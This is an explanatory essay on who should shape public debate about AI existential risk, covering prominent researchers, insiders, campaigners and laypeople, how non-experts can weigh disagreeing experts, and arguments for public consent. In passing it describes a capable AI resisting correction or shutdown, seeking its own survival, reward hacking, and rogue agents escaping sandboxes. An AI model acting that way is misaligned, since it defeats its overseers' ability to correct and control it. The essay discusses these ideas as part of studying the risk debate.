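# Who should take part in public debate about AI safety: prominent researchers, practitioners and the public

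## The question and the people involved

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of them. Much of the public debate about it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A few famous scientists and company heads have led that debate. In September 2026 one of them briefed US senators, and a week later another addressed the United Nations Security Council. Many people who follow the debate from outside the field, and some who work in it, say it leaves them out, although they would have to live with the results.

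### The complaint

In *Architects of Our Own Demise*, Roko (2023) called for AI development to stop and for the hardware behind it to be destroyed. The post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that has carried much of the discussion of AI risk. A self-described "complete layperson" with a strong interest in science replied that some very smart people in the field, including the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, seemed to put the risk at basically zero, while others were very worried. Any argument for a shutdown therefore reached this reader already "both rejected and accepted by others who know more than me about AI".

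The reader had considered weighing the arguments without regard to who holds them, but a layperson has reason to doubt their own reasoning on this subject. An argument that has failed to persuade people who know more may contain a flaw that the layperson cannot see, whether the argument is reassuring or alarming. Before supporting a shutdown, the reader wanted an explanation of why the experts disagreed. The reader pointed out that climate scientists had mostly come to agree within fifteen years of the Charney report, a 1979 American assessment of global warming.

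Some lay readers get past this point. In 2023, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a shutdown in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, and a forum commenter collected friends' reactions. One friend could not easily see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but accepted that experts knew more, took seriously that some of them believed it, and concluded that a drastic slowdown made sense.

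A more political version of the complaint appeared in November 2023, just after the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *The public has been shut out of the AI debate*, Norman Lewis argues that officials and technology executives fixed the agenda before anyone consulted the public. He suggests they might have paid more attention to job losses, errors in facial recognition and false findings in cancer screening if they had asked. Lewis offers no survey to support this, and the concerns he attributes to the public match his own, since he regards AI takeover as a fantasy. Kevin Frazier makes the democratic point more simply in *The societal disruption of artificial intelligence*. He asks, "Was I the only one who missed election day?" and writes that a few people are making the important decisions about AI.

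Professionals make the complaint too. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, co-author of a book on machine morality, said organisers had deliberately kept him out of key events, according to the Carnegie Council's *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?* The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has better access to the debate than almost anyone, objected in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) that a small group in a handful of countries was deciding the matter, when "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all".

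Lewis and Bengio object to the same small group, even though Lewis thinks the danger is imaginary and Bengio thinks it is imminent. The LessWrong reader has a different problem. Nobody had excluded that reader from the debate, and opening it further might only have given them more experts who disagreed with one another.

### Who takes part

Three prominent researchers, scientists known outside their field, appear repeatedly: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI. Hinton, who also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He told Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, that humanity might turn out to have been better off without the technology. Bengio, a professor in Montreal,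 is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He wants governments to license the most advanced systems. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, now heads his own company. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

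LeCun is alone among the three, but other prominent researchers share his view. Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that warnings of extinction were science fiction, and Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, found that he still thought so three years later. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, uses nearly the same phrase about "superintelligence", the idea of an AI far more capable than any human.

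Besides the famous researchers, the debate involves practitioners, meaning everyone who builds or studies AI for a living. Each camp likes to claim their support. The LessWrong reader understood LeCun to believe that the worried experts were a very small minority, and at first thought Yudkowsky seemed to agree. After another commenter doubted this, the reader described Yudkowsky as claiming that most researchers were worried but few spoke out. The exchange suggests that it is hard to learn what a profession thinks from its best-known members.

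Some practitioners are also insiders, meaning they work or have worked at a company developing the most advanced AI, or belong to the circle around such companies. Insiders include chief executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Jacob Coxon, a young researcher little known to the public until he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that spread across social media.

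Campaigners form part of civil society, the organised groups outside government and business. Their groups include PauseAI and Stop the AI Race, which held a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that the protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The article also profiles John Sherman, who spent decades in television and video production and says he knew nothing about AI until a couple of years ago. He now runs the AI Risk Network, so ordinary citizens can become campaigners fairly easily. Few had done so by June 2025, when Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* asked where the protests were.

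The public are people who have no professional role in AI but are affected by it. Some know one part of the subject first-hand. Transformer mentions content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, and women who have been humiliated with fabricated sexual images.

### Four claims in one complaint

People who object to the state of the debate tend not to distinguish between four claims: that a few voices dominate, that outsiders feel excluded, that who is heard depends on experience inside the technology world, and that all this is wrong.

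A researcher can measure whether a few voices dominate by counting who appears in news reports or who is invited to testify. Hinton addressed the senators' briefing on 16 September 2026, as Ma (2026) noted in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, and Bengio spoke at the Security Council on the 23rd. That is remarkable access for two scientists, but single events don't show how much of the whole debate they fill.

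Evidence that people feel excluded has to come from those people themselves. In the readers' comments at Transformer, one self-described "normie", or ordinary outsider, says that newcomers to AI safety organisations who do not share the prevailing pessimism are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another commenter describes people who take the courses, volunteer and finally get hired, only to meet a culture closed to outsiders. These two unsigned comments show that some people feel excluded, but not how many. The feeling also does not depend on a few people dominating the debate. A debate with thousands of participants can still seem closed to someone who cannot follow it, and Yudkowsky's lay reader, who trusted the experts, voiced no resentment at leaving the matter to them.

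The claim about inside experience is harder to test because it is a claim about cause. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls Hinton one of the more credible pessimists "because he worked for Google for many years". But the same sentence adds that people know him as the godfather of AI, and one man's case can't show which reason makes him credible. Bengio gets similar attention from a university post, which suggests that scientific fame is the reason, while Coxon's case suggests that the employer matters, because Coxon had no such fame.

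Bengio and Jordan disagree about whether insiders deserve the hearing they get. Bengio thinks they do, because scientists at the leading companies often notice dangers months before a model reaches the public, as the Chinese journalist 董 reported in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* Jordan thinks the young ones mostly do not. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of them are naive 25-year-olds who do no engineering and know that resigning will bring them attention.

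Even if careful research confirmed all of the factual claims, people who accepted the findings could still disagree about whether anything was wrong. Someone who thinks the debate exists to get the science right could be content with a few well-informed participants, but anyone who believes that people exposed to a danger are owed a say in it would object however well informed those participants were.

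### Four tasks in a debate about risk

People might disagree less about who should take part if they first asked what the participants are supposed to do. A debate about risk involves establishing facts, estimating probabilities, judging what level of risk is acceptable, and deciding what to do. A person can be excellent at one of these tasks and no better than a layperson at another.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's estimate of a roughly 10% chance that AI destroys humanity. He argued in a podcast interview that a number does not become science because a scientist says it, as the Korean outlet NewsTomato reported in *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임* (2026). According to the Chinese technology site 快科技, in *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), Huang also recalled Hinton predicting that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years and saying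 that medical schools should stop admitting students. Radiologists are still at work. Huang says this is because they also diagnose disease and care for patients, even though machines can analyse scans better than people, and because hospitals able to read scans faster ended up needing more doctors. If Huang is right, Hinton understood the technology but misjudged how it would affect hospitals' need for doctors.

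Hinton called his 10% extinction figure a not unreasonable estimate but added, as 快科技 also reported, that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible one. Within six weeks, newspapers had attributed two more figures to him. One was 10–20% over the coming decades, from a Guardian interview that the Chinese site DoNews summarised in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*; the other was 1%, in the headline of Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. The figures may refer to different periods or outcomes. Such estimates may be so loose because, as someone wrote in reply to the LessWrong layperson, arguments about existential risk are closer to philosophy than to science, with informal terms and no tested models, so expertise in existing systems may not carry over to future ones.

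Hinton told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something very serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. With that comparison, he moved from how likely a disaster is to how much risk is acceptable, which a bus driver can judge as well as a Nobel laureate like Hinton. The driver might accept a greater risk than Hinton would if AI seemed likely to cure a sick child.

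Knowledge alone does not give anyone the authority to decide. Hinton could brief the senators, but only they could vote on a law. Bengio respected this division, perhaps without intending to, in his speech to the Security Council. He asked that developers demonstrate the safety of their systems to independent experts, and also that everyone share in the decisions. The two demands are compatible because checking a system is a different job from deciding whether the world should have it.

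The tasks are less sequential than the list implies, because somebody has to choose which facts to establish. Nextgov's *Experts alone can't handle AI* (2023) quotes Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who warns that if a society never asks the questions people care about, science cannot give it the right answers. Lewis's complaint about Bletchley is fundamentally about which questions get asked. Researchers who study only loss of control will have little to tell a patient about faulty cancer screening, however good their work is.

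### The language barrier

Nobody kept the LessWrong reader out of the discussion. Anyone could read the post, the reader's comment drew courteous answers, and one person who worked in AI offered a private conversation. But elsewhere in the 76-comment thread, one participant asks another whether "a sovereign implementing CEV would result in a good enough world", and nobody in the exchange explains the terms, which regulars already know. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. A "sovereign" here is an AI that acts on the world by its own authority. Long, dense posts of this sort carry more weight in the AI safety world than the mainstream press does, according to Transformer, so a newcomer who skips them misses much of the argument.

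Academic training in another field does not necessarily help people understand AI research. Brigitte Nerlich, who writes about science and language at the University of Nottingham, describes in *Public engagement with AI* (2025) following AI researchers on social media and mostly failing to understand them. She used a chatbot for help with the vocabulary. Much of what she could not grasp was mathematics, such as the vectors and gradients that researchers use to describe what happens inside a model.

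Familiar words also cause misunderstandings. Nerlich observes that to most people, "alignment" suggests making AI good or safe in some general way. Researchers often mean a specific technical problem, such as reward hacking or distributional shift. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure its developers set without doing the job they wanted. In distributional shift, a system encounters conditions unlike those of its training. A member of the public and a researcher can therefore talk about alignment for some time before either notices that they mean different things.

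The term "safety" is also ambiguous. A commenter on Roko's post complained that a person worried about extinction will take "AI safety" to mean work that makes extinction less likely, while many researchers with that job title are making current chatbots behave properly. The commenter thought AI companies benefit from the confusion.

People who know the field disagree about how hard it is for lay people to follow the debate. The AI worker who offered to talk with the layperson said that the case for concern was "not complicated or technical, if you explain it right". Akshyae Singh, who runs a training programme for online video makers, told Transformer much the same and said his parents would understand it. Nerlich is less hopeful because she thinks the most important insights about how AI behaves often arise in the mathematics, which lay people cannot follow. They may all be right, since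 they have different tasks in mind. A person can understand why building a machine that nobody can control might be dangerous, and say how much of that danger is tolerable, without knowing calculus. Checking a company's claim that its latest model is under control takes much more technical knowledge, so most of the public has to rely on somebody else to do it.

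## How a non-expert can choose between experts who disagree

The LessWrong reader who could not choose between LeCun and the worried experts faced an old problem. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks whether an ordinary person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*. He asked whether a novice can have good reason to believe one person over another when both claim expertise and they contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject solid enough to settle the dispute, and no time to become an expert.

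The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Alvin Goldman replied that laypeople can have other reasons to think one expert's case is better than another's. They can consider the arguments, how many other experts agree, prizes and other appraisals by qualified people, signs of bias, and how often each expert has been right before. All five are of limited help in the dispute between Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on one side and Yann LeCun on the other, partly because the three men have had similar careers.

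### Following the arguments

Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check. But a novice can still watch the experts argue, and if one answers every objection while the other keeps failing to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this evidence is delicate, because a practised debater can seem well informed without being so.

In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), the Korean outlet iNews24 reported the case LeCun made in Seoul that October. He said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it only reproduces knowledge people already have. He also said that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually and in many fields. With proper safety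 standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual argument for concern. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. A machine cannot achieve any goal once somebody has switched it off, so a capable enough system would probably resist correction. If it were far more capable than people, it would probably succeed.

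A non-expert can see without any mathematics that LeCun's remark about present AI doesn't address this argument, which concerns future systems. His point about gradual progress does answer the scenarios in which a machine takes over suddenly, but not a newer group in which people lose control little by little as AI takes over economic and political decisions. Jedlička (2026) reviews these newer scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* and finds a gap in them too, because they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. LeCun's faith in safety standards, on the other hand, assumes that people would react in time.

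A novice can judge only part of a technical dispute. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. To tell whether the sandbox failed or the agent did something that should worry people wherever it ran, a novice would need technical records and the skill to read them.

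The two sides also seldom argue in a form that a novice could follow to the end. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics of existential risk make their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it systematically. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a sceptic might want independent confirmation of this finding. Still, news readers will mostly find one expert's statement followed by another's, and rarely a longer exchange in which the experts answer each other's replies.

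### Counting endorsements

A novice who cannot judge the arguments may be tempted to count heads. Probability theory shows how much a head is worth.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and an expert is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio, so one endorsement raises them to 2 to 4, or 33%. A second expert who reached the same view independently doubles the odds again, to 4 to 4, or 50%. A third such expert raises them to 8 to 4, or 67%.

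The calculation changes if the second expert listened to the first. The odds then rise by this ratio:

P(second endorses, given that the first did and the claim is true) ÷ P(second endorses, given that the first did and the claim is false)

Someone who signs whatever the first expert signs will sign with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman proved that this also holds for followers who don't always copy. A person who copies the first expert 80% of the time, whether the expert is right or wrong, adds no evidence either. To add evidence, a signatory must be more likely to sign when the claim is true, perhaps because they checked the first expert's reasoning and would have caught some of the mistakes. The table includes such a signatory, who follows the first expert 80% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it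 is false.

| Experts endorsing | All independent | Later ones partly check | Later ones only follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 47% | 33% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 87% | 33% |

*'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI. If they had all reached that view independently, the first ten signatures would have practically settled the matter. But The Logic (2023) describes how the president of the Future of Life Institute emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena had signed another of the institute's letters two months earlier and may well have had his own reasons, but an organiser who leads with famous names is not collecting independent opinions.

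Letters also leave out everyone who declined to sign. In a field of 100,000 people, a claim that only 1% believe can still get a thousand signatures. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives the example of the Oregon Petition, which disputed global warming and claimed 31,072 signers in 2008. Only 3,697 of them claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. Scientific American sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science. It found one active researcher, and six people who said they would not sign again.

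A letter with many signatures can still show that a view has respectable supporters. According to *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post about how far to trust Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, critics of the AI safety movement used to object that few modern machine-learning experts endorsed it. Support from Hinton and Bengio was almost enough to answer that objection. A thousand more signatures would add much less evidence than a reader might expect, unless the signatories had examined the question independently.

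Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. There is at least one way an expert's followers can provide evidence of reliability. If a reader does not know how reliable Hinton is, and hundreds of competent people carefully chose to follow him over other experts, their choice is evidence about his reliability. It would be weak evidence if they chose him because he was famous.

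Of the three prizewinners, Hinton and Bengio endorse the claim and LeCun rejects it. If experts are as good at rejecting false claims as at endorsing true ones, LeCun's dissent halves the odds and cancels one endorsement, leaving the reader with a 33% probability that the claim is true. Even that figure assumes the three formed their views independently, but LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, and Bengio later assisted LeCun at Bell Labs.

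Counting more experts does not help much. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of five experts said no. Goldman thinks a novice can learn almost nothing from a narrow majority, since the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent. The quality of the dissent is more interesting. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie reject the extinction scenario in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, and they are not copying their famous colleagues. Richards holds a post at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, where Hinton used to work.

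### Prizes, interests and past predictions

A novice can learn from prizes and appointments what qualified people think of an expert. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, so it doesn't help a novice choose between them, and neither that award nor Hinton's Nobel Prize was given for foresight about disasters. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that the European Commission chose Bengio in 2024 to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. That appointment is closer to the subject, but officials can be as impressed by a famous name as anyone else.

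An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bengio does best by this standard. According to Fortune (2023), he was the only one of the three who did not take a job with a technology giant. Hinton has since left his job. LeCun argues that AI needs a new kind of system that understands the physical world, and his own company wants to build one.

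That is a reason to discount LeCun's reassurance somewhat, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. The worried side has interests as well. The Logic describes the open letters as part of a coordinated and well-funded effort to persuade policymakers, and a scientist who has warned the Security Council would find it embarrassing to change his mind. Goldman says that bias is hardest to detect when a whole research community shares it. People are more likely to take up safety research if they expect AI to be dangerous and more likely to build AI if they expect it to be safe, so agreement within either group may partly reflect who joined.

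Goldman thought an expert's past predictions might be the novice's best guide. People without training can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. The three pioneers have one large success of this kind. They kept working on neural networks when most AI researchers preferred systems that manipulate symbols, and continued through a dry period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. They turned out to be right.

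Pioneers on both sides were right about neural networks, so that success favours neither. The forum post on the pioneers also suggests they were partly lucky. They chose neural networks because brains are made of neurons, whereas the method probably works for mathematical reasons that nobody understood well at the time. A commenter objected that the brain's abilities were a perfectly good reason to imitate it. The post adds that the pioneers, like nearly everyone else, failed to predict how fast AI would advance in the years around 2020. It recommends giving them more weight than most sources, but less than a leading expert in a more settled science.

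Track records are also hard to use for judging predictions about extinction. If Hinton is right, nobody will be left to confirm it, and no particular date will prove LeCun right, because extinction could still happen later. Novices can only check smaller predictions along the way, such as LeCun's that progress will stay gradual.

### When there is no consensus

Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman about laypeople's ability to judge experts. She wanted to show that someone with a high-school education and a web browser could work out whom to believe about climate change. Her method starts by ranking expertise on an eight-level scale. Laypeople are at the bottom, scientists from other fields are a little higher, researchers who publish in the field are higher still, and the field's leaders, including winners of major prizes, are at the top.

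She then asks whether the experts are honest. Conflicts of interest, faked data, misleading statistics and false accounts of what opponents say all count against them. Finally, she asks whether they answer to other researchers. Scientists fail this test if they take their ideas to the press before making their case to colleagues, or keep repeating a claim after somebody has refuted it. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. Even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not answered the palaeontologist.

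The method gives a clear answer on climate change. Anderson found that 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming, and that 32 national science academies endorsed the theory. On AI risk, the method stops helping almost immediately. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all have the highest level of expertise, at least if the relevant field is AI, and all three take their case to the press, so neither test distinguishes between them. The final stage is to find a consensus among trustworthy experts, and there isn't one. Anderson advises suspending judgement in that situation, which is roughly what the LessWrong reader did.

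However, a person who suspends judgement about whether AI will kill everyone must still decide what to do meanwhile. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023), a philosopher who helped run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had called talk of AI doom fearmongering. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. Hinton's 10% is a million times higher. Even if a reader thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that Hinton's figure is right, that leaves a risk of at least one in ten thousand, which is a thousand times Price's limit.

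Disagreement among experts therefore weakens LeCun's position more than Hinton's. Hinton needs only to show that the danger is not negligible, but LeCun, who says he is not worried at all, has to be nearly certain he is right. Such confidence is hard to justify when people with the same qualifications disagree. A reader who starts out giving the danger a 20% chance of being real, and then hears one equally credible expert on each side, should still put it at 20%, not zero, because the two opinions cancel out.

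The 20% does not come from the arithmetic, and somebody who started at one in a billion would end there too. Price also considers the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block any technology by imagining a big enough catastrophe. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. That may be right, but the novice still has to decide which experts to trust.

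Price's principle is also more useful for deciding when to take a risk seriously than for deciding how much to give up to avoid it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Mandatory safety tests for AI would cost little if LeCun were right. A complete shutdown could lead to the deaths of patients whom AI might have helped to cure. An undecided reader therefore has much stronger reason to support the tests than the shutdown.

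### Which field AI risk belongs to

Anderson's ladder ranks people within a field, so it matters which field a question falls in. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) discusses experts who pass judgement outside their own field. The chemist Linus Pauling had two Nobel Prizes when he announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers tested the idea and found that it did not work. According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Trespassers lack one or both, and often fail to notice because they would need the missing knowledge to spot their mistakes.

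Ballantyne calls questions that belong to several fields at once "hybridized", and AI risk looks like one of them. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors divide the argument into two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Machine-learning researchers know a great deal about the first, although it also depends on money and electricity supplies. The second depends partly on the technical question of what goals a trained system would have, and partly on how governments, companies and ordinary people would respond. Jedlička cites a model of AI improving itself without limit in which there are "no external disruptions" apart from scarce resources, an assumption that a historian would challenge.

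The best reason to trust the builders is that people who make a thing often know how it will fail. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Hinton's alarm also grew out of his technical work. While developing a learning method inspired by the brain, he came to think that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, was going to be better than any such method. Few people are better placed to make that comparison, and his conclusion is a reason to expect machines that learn better than people do.

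However, Boisjoly knew the actual seal, while nobody has yet built the machine that Hinton fears. Skills also transfer poorly between settings. Ballantyne describes Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street but could not solve similar problems on paper at school. He considers three excuses a trespasser might offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that the trespasser's own evidence already settles the question, or that the trespasser's skills carry over. The first two are implausible for a question as unsettled as AI risk. The third requires a record of success in the new field, and if Huang's account of the radiologists is fair, Hinton has made at least one badly wrong prediction about how society responds to AI.

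LeCun is in no better position when he says that proper standards will keep AI safe, because that is a claim about regulators and competing companies, which a Turing Award does not qualify him to judge. Even AI experts may not know the arguments about risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. On the other side, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports the common complaint that many leading safety researchers do not write code and so are unqualified to judge.

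People skilled at building neural networks have authority on part of the AI safety question but very little on the rest, so it helps to ask which part a given statement concerns. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, does this with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic. Marcus accepts that after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon can testify to what people there are thinking. He does not accept Coxon's warning that humanity might be gone in five years, and he complains that the media rarely separate the two kinds of claim.

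Warning people against trespassing, or judging matters outside their field, is risky because someone has to decide where each field's boundaries lie. The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises this objection against Ballantyne. If AI companies could establish that only their own staff understand AI safety, they could dismiss every outside critic as a trespasser. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders are justified more often than most philosophers have thought, provided they have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require trespassing, and recommends doing it with people who know the other field.

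### Staying out, or holding views loosely

If a Nobel laureate should hesitate before making claims about AI risk, perhaps a layperson should say nothing. Laypeople cannot check the technical premises, and they are not neutral judges of experts. Anderson reports an experiment in which people read statements by climate scientists with excellent credentials. When the scientist said that warming was a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called the scientist a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the scientist said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%. A novice choosing between Hinton and LeCun could easily trust the one whose view fits their values and believe they had judged his expertise.

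This is a good reason for non-experts to be humble, but not for them to stay silent. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions, but he thinks it can be quite proper to look into questions beyond one's competence. A rule that non-experts must stay out of hybridized questions would, if applied strictly, exclude almost everybody, including Hinton and LeCun. Laypeople could not obey the rule by deferring to the experts either, because they would first have to decide which experts to defer to, which means judging the dispute they were supposed to stay out of.

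Asking laypeople to hold their views tentatively is more reasonable. A person might put the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 20%, say what would change their mind, and check whether they would still trust the same scientist if he had said the opposite. It is fair to ask the same of experts. Hinton's admission that nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate meets this standard better than LeCun's complete lack of worry.

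People who hold a view loosely can change it too much, though. The forum post on the pioneers mentions a friend who was unconvinced by the case for AI risk until Hinton spoke out, then shifted drastically. On the assumptions used above, one endorsement should raise a person's confidence from 20% to 33%. Reaching 80% would take four independent endorsements.

It is good to be tentative about what AI will do, but not necessarily about how much risk to accept. Someone unsure whether the risk is 1% or 10% can still be quite sure that either is too high.

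## Arguments for and against giving the public a say

People who think the public should have influence over AI, and not just a right to an opinion about it, give four main reasons: nobody should face a serious risk without consenting to it, technical knowledge does not show how much risk is acceptable, laypeople know things that experts don't, and large, varied groups reason better than small, similar ones. These reasons call for different kinds of participation. Learning what laypeople know requires hearing from only a few well-chosen people, but getting the public's consent requires asking everyone.

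### Consenting to risk

One argument for giving the public a say is that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. The idea goes back to Roman law, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form. Fung and Gray introduce it in *The All-Affected Principle* with the story of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. The weather improves in some countries and worsens in others, people abroad have no democratic way to object, and one country eventually sends soldiers. A company building an AI that its own scientists think could kill everyone is in roughly the billionaire's position, though no country would benefit if that happened. *The Right to AI* applies the principle to systems that already shape who gets a loan or a university place.

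*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues that people who want to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, must show that the risks are manageable, and that their opponents should not have to show the reverse. Most ethical debate concerns how to give such a system the right goals, which assumes that somebody should build it. The paper treats whether to build it as a separate question.

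Medicine is the usual model for consent, but it is an awkward model for public decisions about AI. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out, medical consent lets a single patient overrule many experts. That works because the treatment happens to the patient's own body. Nobody would ever build an AI system or pass a safety law if each of the world's eight billion people could veto it. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, objects to applying the medical idea to collective decisions of this kind.

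Defenders of participation can argue that the public should have influence without having a veto. Fung and Gray mention several weaker forms, including a vote, a chance to speak at a hearing, and a law that obliges decision-makers to consider the people they affect. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that consent means little unless people can withdraw it, so the public needs a way to report problems with AI systems already in use, and the reports need to have consequences. Such reporting would work well for a biased hiring program, which a company can take off the market, but would be useless against a system that nobody can switch off. If Hinton is right about the danger, somebody has to ask the public before such a system is put into use.

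Defining the public is harder. Dahl doubted his own principle after a Latin American friend said, half-seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that sort of conclusion and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a possible effect is enough, or whether it must be probable or actual. Almost everyone could agree that advanced AI might affect the whole world. But if only probable effects count, the experts would have to settle their dispute about the risk before anyone could tell whom to consult about it.

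*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* objects that if people's rights to participate depend on their interests, those rights need not be equal, because some people have more at stake. The risk of extinction largely avoids this objection, since everyone's life is at stake and the differences are small. Future generations cannot take part, but Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that leaving them out does not violate the principle, because people alive today cannot affect distant generations in the relevant sense.

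In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct a rival principle that gives a vote on laws only to those who must obey them. This principle fits existing parliaments much better, but it would leave a Kenyan with no say over an American law on AI systems that could kill Kenyans. The argument from consent is therefore more useful for showing that a few companies lack the authority to take such a risk than for identifying anyone who has it.

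### Deciding what risk is acceptable

Martin Delaney took part in a trial of a drug that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The side effects ended the trial, but Delaney thought he had got a fair deal. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, he later became an AIDS activist and argued that patients, not doctors, should judge which risks were worth running. Doctors knew far more than Delaney about nerves, but they could not work out from that knowledge how much feeling in the feet a cure was worth.

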